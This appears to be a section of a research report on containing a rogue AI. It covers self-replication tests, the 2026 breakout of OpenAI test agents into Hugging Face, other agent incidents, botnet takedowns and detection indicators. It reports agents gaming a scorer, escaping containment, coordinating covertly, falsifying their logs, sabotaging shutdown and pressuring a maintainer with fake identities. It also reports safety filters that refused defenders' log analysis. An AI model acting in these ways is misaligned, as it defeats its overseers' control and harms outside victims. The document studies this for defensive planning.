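Tests have partly measured how AI systems perform against **defended targets**. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, and the two Astra models got through it, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protections for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results should not be read as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, and that they give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, which quotes him, adds that the simulated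 network may be more secure than many real ones.

Air and colleagues measured how much hardware the models need, but they assumed that suitable servers are available. The largest Qwen model ran on two H100s, data-center processors that rent for $5 to $8 an hour as a pair, and the smaller ones ran on a single older processor. The researchers did not count the servers with suitable processors or test how many an agent could break into. They expect that the most capable closed models may need substantially more hardware.

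**The size of the weights** was a modest obstacle between well-connected machines. The largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a plausible speed between data centers, but about 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, closer to a home connection's upload speed. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the published weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. A closed model has no public source, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could get past the real security around a developer's weights.

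Controlled tests measure **payment and identity checks** only in simplified form. By the third quarter of 2025, obtaining money and computing power were among the RepliBench stages where models did best, but AISI warns that models that succeed at its tasks may not succeed at the real equivalents. The replication experiments did not test these checks because the agents took over machines that the researchers had already paid for.

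The idea that a copy could **stay undetected for weeks** is almost entirely an assumption. The longest GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted about 59 hours, according to TecnoAndroid, and the chain across four machines took less than three hours. Nobody was trying to stop either. RepliBench tests whether a model can keep access to a machine, and models did poorly at this in 2025, but those tasks are also simplified. Estimates of how long a copy would survive are therefore based mostly on how long human intruders go unnoticed, although a running copy would usually be easier to notice than a human intruder.

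## What happened when AI agents reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several organizations got into other people's computer systems. These incidents give some idea of how long a real agent can go unnoticed and who could stop it. The July attack on Hugging Face is by far the best documented. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published a reconstruction, and OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' logs.

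OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The company started tens of thousands of agents and switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with more safeguards.

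### How the response went

The timeline below combines the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet from a training run | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access around this time |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of an internal software service | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
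| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and removed it |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
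| July 19 | Spread through OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shut down the research models involved |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's later reconstruction, the agents took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 and spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Over a weekend, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes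 on any day.

The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do this without knowing whose agents they were, but it could not switch them off. It is unclear how much these measures helped end the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, but they do not know why.

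Hugging Face also found that commercial AI models would not help analyze the attack logs, because their safety filters could not tell a responder from an attacker. Other defenders should expect the same problem. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack almost by accident. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it called again because, while investigating the July 19 alert, it had found Hugging Face credentials that needed cancelling. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights Hugging Face's reply that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI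 server during its investigation, but the two companies made the connection only when they compared their findings.

OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the July 19 alert, which is fast by the standards of corporate security. The agents still made some of their largest gains in that time. They read 956 stored passwords and keys, gained full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. One agent finished its assigned task three minutes before responders started shutting the tests down.

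Most of the delay came before that alert, by which time the agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days. OpenAI stopped the tests 22 days after the June 27 alert and 54 days after agents first reached the internet in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

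The agents that responders were looking at in June had the job of hacking, so an alert about hacking looked normal. Once responders had traced the activity to a test, they had an innocent explanation for it. The rebuild in early July fixed the flaws they had found, but OpenAI's incident leaders did not realize that the agents were cooperating through a shared message board. The agents were online again within about a day of the tests resuming.

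OpenAI's cleanup also shows how hard it is to remove AI agents completely, even under good conditions. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control, so stopping the first group would not have been enough. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that everything using that family of research models had shut down, but they found one more version running on July 29. OpenAI owned the computers and knew which models it had built, advantages that people hunting a rogue AI on strangers' machines would not have.

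### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

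Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents given these tasks tried to cheat and began working together to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they had worked out what the correct answers would look like, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

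In July, Fortune (2026) had reported a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. In both accounts, the agents were pursuing a good score. But in Wijk and colleagues' account, they were working against people's checks on their behavior, which is closer to what planners fear. The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they joined it anyway.

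Crawley and Tanaka propose that a population can pass a critical size if its members become more successful by sharing discoveries. The July agents did share discoveries, and together they reached goals that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, issued about 10% of assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The agents' cooperation supports the assumption behind the theory, but nobody has measured how their chance of success rose with their number, so the evidence doesn't show where a critical size might lie.

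Agents falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. The falsifications they found were all small, but responders who rely on an agent's own logs to reconstruct an attack would still need to check those logs against records the agent could not reach.

The review did not cover OpenAI's response, so the times for each step inside the company rest on OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face's separate reconstruction supports the dates of the attack itself. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the researchers say that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

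### Other incidents, and who could have stopped them

Anthropic's models broke into three organizations' systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network* reports that Anthropic discovered this only when it later reviewed 141,006 test sessions. Anthropic was running the tests and could have ended them, but it did not know about the break-ins at the time.

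AISI had its own incident on July 28. According to the cybersecurity site Rankiteo, agents running on seven different models took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs of a test with open internet access. In the worst case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Unlike AISI, the maintainer could not end the runs and could only refuse the change. AISI disclosed the incident a week later. When it later tested GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked targets even when it was uncertain whether they were real. Rankiteo also reports that in some real incidents, models mistook real components for simulated ones before acting without permission.

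Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using a largely dormant German-language programming wiki as a private message board. The wiki's owners could have shut it down, but that would not have stopped the agents. The same month, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent got into government health portals, including one with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the Australian case as part of a series of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

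In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of agents going rogue, the first batch released under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

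On September 20, another agent escaped during a training session at OpenAI. Five days later, the company announced a pause in training and evaluation of its most advanced models. A lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November claims that the pause lasted only five days and work had resumed by October 1, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has yet tested these claims. The pause was a much broader measure than ending one test, and OpenAI could order it without anyone else's agreement because the models were on its own computers.

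In the mildest case, an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them, and nobody had to intervene. OpenAI disclosed the incident on November 18, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behavior came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

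The organizations running these agents were able to stop them, but often did not know that something was wrong or had not decided to act. If a rogue AI had copies of itself elsewhere, the people who noticed it might also have no control over the machines it was running on.

### Testing what reports say about causes

News reports usually describe what an agent did wrong but seldom establish why. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to test the reported causes by experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident on an isolated computer, along with a matched control that lacks only the reported cause. Current models then attempt the same task in both versions.

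In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live website shared one database. In the reconstruction of this incident, running the software's tests erases live data, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of their sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

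For a given model $M$, the study measures the effect of a hazard as

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

where $h$ is the harm and $H$ is the hazard that the report blames. The notation $do(H)$ means that the experimenters put the hazard there themselves, so a difference between the two versions cannot come from some other feature of the original setting. For this to work, the two versions must differ only in the hazard, and the harm must be possible with it and impossible without it. The researchers checked this by having a model act recklessly in both. They also required that an ordinary way of doing the task would lead past the hazard, and that no detail be added that might push the model toward the mistake.

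Researchers produced 108 replications covering 96 of 253 reported incidents. The reported harm occurred in 89% of the replications. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

Of 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The agents did what their task required but missed an ordinary danger, such as the shared database. In the replication of the Australian case, the models entered the restricted part of the health portal in 14 of 15 sessions when the browser held a saved sign-in, and in none of 30 control sessions. Defenses that search for malicious instructions would miss cases like these because they contain no such instructions. A warning that named the danger and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, and brought it down to 2% for Claude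 Sonnet 4.6. When the user had to confirm actions, the models caused no harm.

These results show that the cause blamed for an incident is enough to produce the harm in today's models. They cannot prove that it caused the original incident, because Wang and colleagues did not have the companies' logs. AI agents did much of the building and checking of the replications, but ordinary code decided whether harm had occurred. The checks tended to be too strict. In one trial, they rejected all 8 faulty replications but also 11 of 18 sound ones.

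Wang and colleagues also had to correct 76 of the 253 original reports and found that 2 contradicted their own sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found that human error was to blame.

The study suggests that most agent incidents so far are accidents that better permissions and warnings could prevent. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern poorly because its agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, so warning them of this would have given them no new information. The remedies that worked on everyday mistakes may therefore do little against the behavior that matters most for contingency planning.

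### Amodei's warning and the case against it

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do far worse. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports his forecast that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027), such a swarm might be able to take control of the whole internet by building a lasting botnet, a network of compromised computers that someone controls without their owners' consent. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Later in September 2026, Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* reported that researchers increasingly found it plausible that an AI system could break away and pursue its own agenda.

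On a less alarming reading of July's events, the agents were pursuing goals that people had given them, in test environments with poor security. OpenAI describes the attack as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, given many agents the same credentials and let the tests continue after an alert. It says the safeguards in its public products would have recognized the behavior as unsafe.

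The agents were pursuing an assigned goal, but that is not very reassuring, because an agent can do serious harm without malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) itself calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. After getting out of OpenAI's test environment, the agents also got into Hugging Face, a working commercial platform. They ran code on 41 of its machines and used previously unknown security flaws. Better test environments would make another escape less likely, but they would not make other companies' systems harder to enter.

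The evidence better supports the calmer reading on whether the agents could have lasted. Amodei's scenario requires persistence, and in July the models depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. OpenAI's chronology of the attack includes no theft of model weights. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary and so a weak source, also states that no agents left the company's network. The agents placed footholds on outside machines so they could send commands and collect results. Cutting off the models would have left those footholds with nothing to direct them.

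Botnet software needs far less computing power than a large language model, so a swarm could still infect many machines while its models stayed in a data center, and some of that software could keep doing damage after the models stopped. In this version of the scenario, the AI system doesn't have to steal its own weights, but the developer has to take a long time to notice, as happened in July. AISI's results from December, when two OpenAI models repeatedly got through its hardest simulated network, make the hacking part of Amodei's forecast more plausible. They are little evidence for the rest of it, because nobody was trying to remove the models. His timetable remains a personal forecast about systems more capable than those of July.

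Alarm can also spread before there is evidence to support it. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a technology contact believed a superintelligence might be responsible, though Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators and companies traced the aviation failure to the installation of a router, JPMorgan's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity. If officials had disconnected networks because of the rumor, they would have added to the disruption.

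As of late 2026, no AI system is known to have sustained itself independently, with copies of itself running on machines that no developer or tester controlled. This conclusion rests partly on close examinations of the most serious incident by Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers. But it also depends on companies finding and reporting what their agents do, which they have often been slow to do. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times during tests and had made only 27 of those cases public.

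## How worms and botnets have been shut down

Nobody has yet had to remove a rogue AI from other people's computers. The closest experience comes from worms, which are programs that spread between computers without human help, and botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals sometimes build using worms. After more than twenty years of practice, defenders are fairly good at cutting criminals off from the machines they infected, but much worse at cleaning those machines.

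The most direct method is to seize the servers that send orders to infected machines. Defenders can also redirect the machines' traffic to computers they control, which issue no orders and record which machines connect. Software companies release patches that close the flaw a worm uses. Police arrest the people in charge and sometimes get a court's permission to delete the malware from private computers. Most large takedowns combine several of these methods.

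| Case | Machines | What stopped it | How long it had run | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2009) | 5 to 13 million | Blocking the addresses where it looked for orders | 12 weeks | Nearly 1 million infected machines six years later |
| Gameover Zeus (2014) | More than 300,000 freed in a weekend | Redirecting its traffic under court orders | Nearly 3 years | Its operators, who rebuilt it |
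| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 | Registering a web address that acted as an off switch | Hours | Encrypted files, and later versions without the switch |
| Emotet (2021) | About 1.6 million in ten months | Seizing its servers and sending a removal command | About 6 years | Enough of the gang to bring it back in ten months |
| Sality (2026) | Up to 1 million at its peak, about 15,000 at the end | Isolating infected machines from one another | 23 years | Other malware it had installed |

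### Conficker and its working group

In October 2008, four weeks before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The worm still spread quickly. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study by The Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that sensors at the research institute SRI International recorded break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour one evening and 115,000 an hour the next morning, a doubling roughly every three hours. By January 2009, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

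Each day, computers infected with the Conficker worm generated a new list of 250 web addresses, the same on every machine, and checked them for instructions. The worm's author could reach the botnet by registering any one of these addresses, so defenders had to block them all. Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists, which let defenders prepare the blocks in advance. Microsoft, security firms, academics and the companies that run domains such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group. By the time they announced the group on February 12, 2009, they had secured every address for the next ten days.

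Four days later, researchers identified a version that could update without using one of these addresses. Within weeks came another version, which chose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 domains, most of them country domains. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help, and some doubted that their own laws allowed it. On April 1, when the new lists came into use, the group blocked every address on them. But it had overlooked two addresses in March, and in total nearly a million machines moved to the new version.

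Missing an address was more dangerous with the short list than with the long one. Machines running the older version tried all 250 addresses, so one missed address could give the worm's author control of every infected computer that was online. Machines running the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000, so each had a 1% chance of trying a single missed address. Out of a million machines, about 10,000 would have reached it. The long list exhausted the defenders more, and some members of the group suspected that this was its purpose.

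In April 2009, the author used the botnet to install a program that sold fake antivirus software, and then fell silent. The Rendon Group credits the working group with preventing the author from controlling the botnet, but bases this judgment largely on interviews with 15 working group members. The Rendon Group also concedes that the author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been scared off by the publicity.

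The effort was also difficult to sustain. In late 2008, the security firm FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, but ran out of money after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees for the work against Conficker. Volunteers did much of the daily work on nights and weekends, and some national registries later refused to keep blocking addresses.

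### Networks without a central server

When a botnet takes its orders from one server, defenders can stop it by seizing that server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes orders along to them, so there is no central server to seize. Suppose each machine lists 20 others chosen at random. If defenders clean 80% of the machines, the chance that a machine still infected has lost all its contacts is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. Defenders would have to clean about 97% before half of the remaining machines lost all their contacts.

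Defenders have done better by interfering with the lists themselves. On May 30, 2014, they took over Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking passwords (Shadowserver, 2014). Court orders allowed US authorities to redirect infected machines to a substitute server. According to the Department of Justice (2014), this freed more than 300,000 computers over the weekend, while investigators in the United States and The Hague worked around the clock to defeat the criminals' countermeasures.

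Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher who helped with the operation, warned in eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* that nothing prevented the gang from rebuilding the botnet from scratch. A new version was circulating by July. US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, as the gang's leader, but he was still free more than a decade later.

Sality shows how long a peer-to-peer botnet can last. It first appeared in 2003 and later gave up central servers. On August 31, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike cut it off with help from the FBI and European police. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that infected machines accepted any newcomer that behaved like a member, without checking its identity. Defenders could therefore join the network and gradually replace the real entries in the machines' peer lists with their own.

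Sality's operator had no good way to fix this weakness. The program spread by attaching itself to other programs on a disk, so an improved version would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet. Its machines still communicated as they had 20 years earlier. Even so, a CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Europol, the EU's police agency, had supported work against Sality since 2017. CrowdStrike, which ran the operation, says the operator cannot recover the botnet, but it is too early for anyone else to have confirmed this.

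The size of a botnet is also hard to measure. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sality infected more than 11 million devices. But Europol's figure, reported in *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026), is 11 million internet addresses over the botnet's lifetime, with at most one million machines under the operator's control at any time. Internet providers often change a computer's address, so one machine can be counted many times. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) notes that such counts can be wrong by a factor of ten within days. Conficker's machines used 223 million addresses in 2009 alone. Anyone using network traffic to estimate how many copies of a rogue AI exist would have the same problem.

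### Deleting a program from other people's computers

Malware occasionally contains an off switch. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, and demanded a ransom. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it kept trying to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address to track the worm. WannaCry stopped if it got a response from the address, so Hutchins halted most of the outbreak within hours without knowing that he would.

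His discovery did not recover any encrypted files, and versions without the switch appeared within days. The switch also protected only machines that could reach the address, so an organization that disconnected from the internet could have lost this protection while the worm kept spreading inside its own network.

Police had more control over Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. In January 2021 they took over its servers and brought it down "from the inside", according to officials quoted in Gizmodo's *‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’ Botnet Disrupted by Global Police Sting*. German police then used the botnet's own command system to send infected machines an update that would delete Emotet on April 25. The update did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. Investigators also sent information to response teams around the world so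 they could notify victims and clean up their systems, according to Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

American authorities have carried out similar removals on a smaller scale. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court warrants to delete a spying program called PlugX from more than 4,200 US computers. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* (Phillips, 2026) reports that federal authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers and linked it to ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims.

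In August 2003, an unknown author released Welchia, a worm apparently meant to remove another worm, Blaster, which had appeared a week earlier. Welchia entered Windows computers without anyone's permission through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster if it found it, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It was also supposed to delete itself in 2004.

The Welchia worm removed Blaster from some computers, but it also infected vulnerable machines that Blaster had never reached. Its constant search for new targets overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September 2003 it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

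Part of the harm Welchia did came from its design. A worm that hunts another worm has to search at least as widely as its target, so it adds a comparable load to the same networks. It also restarts computers regardless of what they are doing. The Emotet removal avoided this harm because the police update did not spread and went only to machines that Emotet already controlled. AI programs released to hunt a rogue AI would also have to avoid these problems.

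### Why infections last and botnets return

The best measurements of how fast people clean up after a takedown come from Conficker. Its author had abandoned it, so the number of infected machines depended mostly on cleaning. Asghari and colleagues compared infections across 62 countries from 2009 to 2014. Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centers to help internet providers notify customers and clean their computers, but the centers had no visible effect on how quickly Conficker disappeared. People seemed to clean infected machines even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP, so many infections probably ended only when someone threw the machine away.

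The number of machines infected with Conficker fell from between 5 and 13 million in late 2009 to nearly one million in 2014, which means it halved about every 16 to 25 months. The growth model's removal rate of 0.07 per day, which would halve a population in ten days, is far too optimistic for machines that nobody looks after. But Conficker may be an extreme case, because Asghari and colleagues think some internet providers no longer considered it enough of a threat to bother their customers about.

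Infected machines are also useful to the next attacker. Asghari and colleagues found that some machines infected with Conficker also had Gameover Zeus. Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet in November 2021 by installing its malware on machines that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled. In December 2024, the German government redirected the traffic of BADBOX, a botnet of consumer devices. NCSC Ireland, the Irish cybersecurity agency, reports that researchers described a successor three months later, and that Shadowserver has since redirected the traffic of nearly three million devices. Criminals had compromised some of these devices before they were sold, so new sales could add more infected devices.

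Publishing the flaw that a botnet uses can slow it down but also help its competitors. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet's growth slowed somewhat after a security firm revealed how it was spreading, but several other botnets copied its technique and competed for the same devices. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices such as routers and webcams.

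### How far the comparison holds

A rogue AI would be easier to find than a worm in one important respect, because it needs far more storage and computing power. Conficker's program was smaller than a megabyte and used so little computing power that owners rarely noticed it. The largest model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests takes up more than 100,000 times as much space, and routers and webcams could not run it. Many of the machines that could run it belong to companies that pay a lot for their processors and have staff to look after them, so responders would deal less often with the neglected home computers on which Conficker survived.

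This advantage applies mainly to running copies, since a dormant copy of that model would fit on an ordinary laptop. It doesn't apply to a conventional botnet that the AI system controlled from a few powerful machines.

The comparison between botnets and AI systems is weakest on what happens after a takedown. Most botnet takedowns cut infected machines off from the person controlling them. The last million copies of Conficker did little because they received no orders. A copy of an AI model that holds its own weights can decide what to do next without orders, so redirecting its traffic would disrupt its cooperation with other copies but would not stop it from acting. The working group could count a botnet as successfully contained with millions of machines still infected, but millions of AI copies still running would be a disaster. Agents that depend on a company's data center would be easier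 to stop, and a court might be able to order the company to cut them off.

An AI system might also adapt faster than earlier attackers did, revising its tools within hours. Conficker's author needed days or weeks to respond to the working group's measures, and Sality's operator could not change the botnet's communications at all. OpenAI's agents took only about a day to get back online in July 2026. Some members of the Conficker group worried that the worm's author was reading their mailing list, which had grown to at least 300 people. An AI system with access to defenders' email could read everything they wrote and act on it immediately.

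But copies that work together must be able to find and recognize one another even as the system adapts, and defenders used this need to get into the Sality botnet. A system that changed its communications too quickly could lose touch with its older copies. How well defenders could exploit this would depend on how carefully the copies checked one another's identity, and there is no evidence on that yet.

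The lack of an operator to arrest may not stop responders from containing a rogue AI. Defenders contained both Conficker and Sality without relying on such an arrest. Conficker's author was still unidentified when The Rendon Group finished its study, although police in several countries arrested people linked to the fake antivirus scheme in 2011. Officials did not name Sality's operator when they announced the takedown. The lack of an operator would matter more after containment. Criminals want money and fear prison, and tend to abandon a botnet that no longer pays. A rogue AI might have no such reason to give up, so responders could not count on the years of neglect that made Conficker harmless.

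Defenders also had time to prepare for most of their successes. The operation against Sality followed years of work and, near the end, weekly calls. But against Conficker, defenders had to find the right people at more than 100 registries while the worm was spreading. Afterwards, ICANN created a standing procedure for waiving its fees in an emergency and began identifying a security contact for each country's registry. Responders to a rogue AI would need similar arrangements with cloud companies and data centers before an incident, because they might not have twelve weeks to make them once it begins.

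## Noticing a rogue AI and confirming what it is

The first sign of a rogue AI could appear in a developer's records, on a cloud company's bills, in network traffic or on a victim's computers. Different organizations hold this evidence, and none of them has all of it. In July 2026, Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in and OpenAI had the records of the agents responsible, but the two companies took about a week to connect the two.

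### Who can see what

Developers can see the most, as long as the model runs on their own machines. They can record an agent's instructions, its written reasoning and every command it runs, and they can watch for large files leaving the computers that store the weights. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agencies ask developers to monitor for unexpected activity and to protect the monitoring systems. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies are particularly concerned about agents copying weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it.

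A developer can't see what a copy of its model is doing on someone else's hardware, including copies made from published weights. But if an agent sends requests to a company's model, the company has a record of every request, wherever the agent is running.

Cloud companies know who opened an account, how the customer pays, which processors they rent and how much data they move in and out. They might notice a new customer who pays with a stolen card, rents several powerful processors and immediately loads a file the size of a large model. Without the stolen card, this would look like an ordinary AI start-up. Cloud companies generally don't inspect what customers run, and some customers use encryption that would prevent it. A rogue AI that had hijacked an established customer's account would be harder to notice, because the name, payment history and hardware would look normal.

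Network operators can see which addresses exchange data, when and how much, but encryption hides most of the contents. Traffic patterns helped defenders map botnets, and they could also reveal copies of a rogue AI that contact one another. Transferring the 119-gigabyte model from Air and colleagues' replication tests would be conspicuous on a home connection, but much less so between data centers. Operators can't see what happens inside a single machine or tell from an encrypted connection whether a person or an AI system is using it.

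Victims see which account signed in and what it read or changed. They usually can't see the agent's instructions or who is running it, and an agent with a stolen password may look like an employee. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the US guidance covers monitoring of models, their supporting software, computers and networks, but omits the accounts and access keys through which agents act. His company sells security services, but he is right about this gap. He also points out that the guidance is mainly for developers, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October affected an outside party.

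Some patterns would be visible only to someone who could combine these records. A suspicious payment at one company, a large transfer at another and a break-in at a third might each look minor. To connect them, the companies would need to describe incidents in the same way and have permission to share what they know.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

During the Cold War, US intelligence analysts listed the preparations an enemy would have to make for an attack, then watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, adapts this method to AI. It uses "indicator" for a behavior that would be worrying if it occurred, and "indication" for documented evidence that it has occurred.

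They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization, or competently pursuing the wrong goal because training failed to reveal the mistake
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behavior after release

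Missing or inconsistent reasoning may point to scheming, and answers that differ between tests and real use may point to deception. These signs are mainly useful to people with access to the model. The most useful sign for cloud companies and victims is an AI acquiring resources without authorization, because this can also show up as unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permission.

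Many of the indications come from experiments. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. They also cite research by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research that found models behaved less covertly when they recognized a test. Good behavior in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

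IST combines the indicators into a scale from 0 to 5. The invented example in the table follows unauthorized resource acquisition through the levels.

| Level | Criteria, in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No indications anywhere | Agents rent only the servers they have permission to rent |
| 1: Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | In a test, an agent tries to rent a server against its instructions |
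| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator | One company finds that its agent has rented a server without permission |
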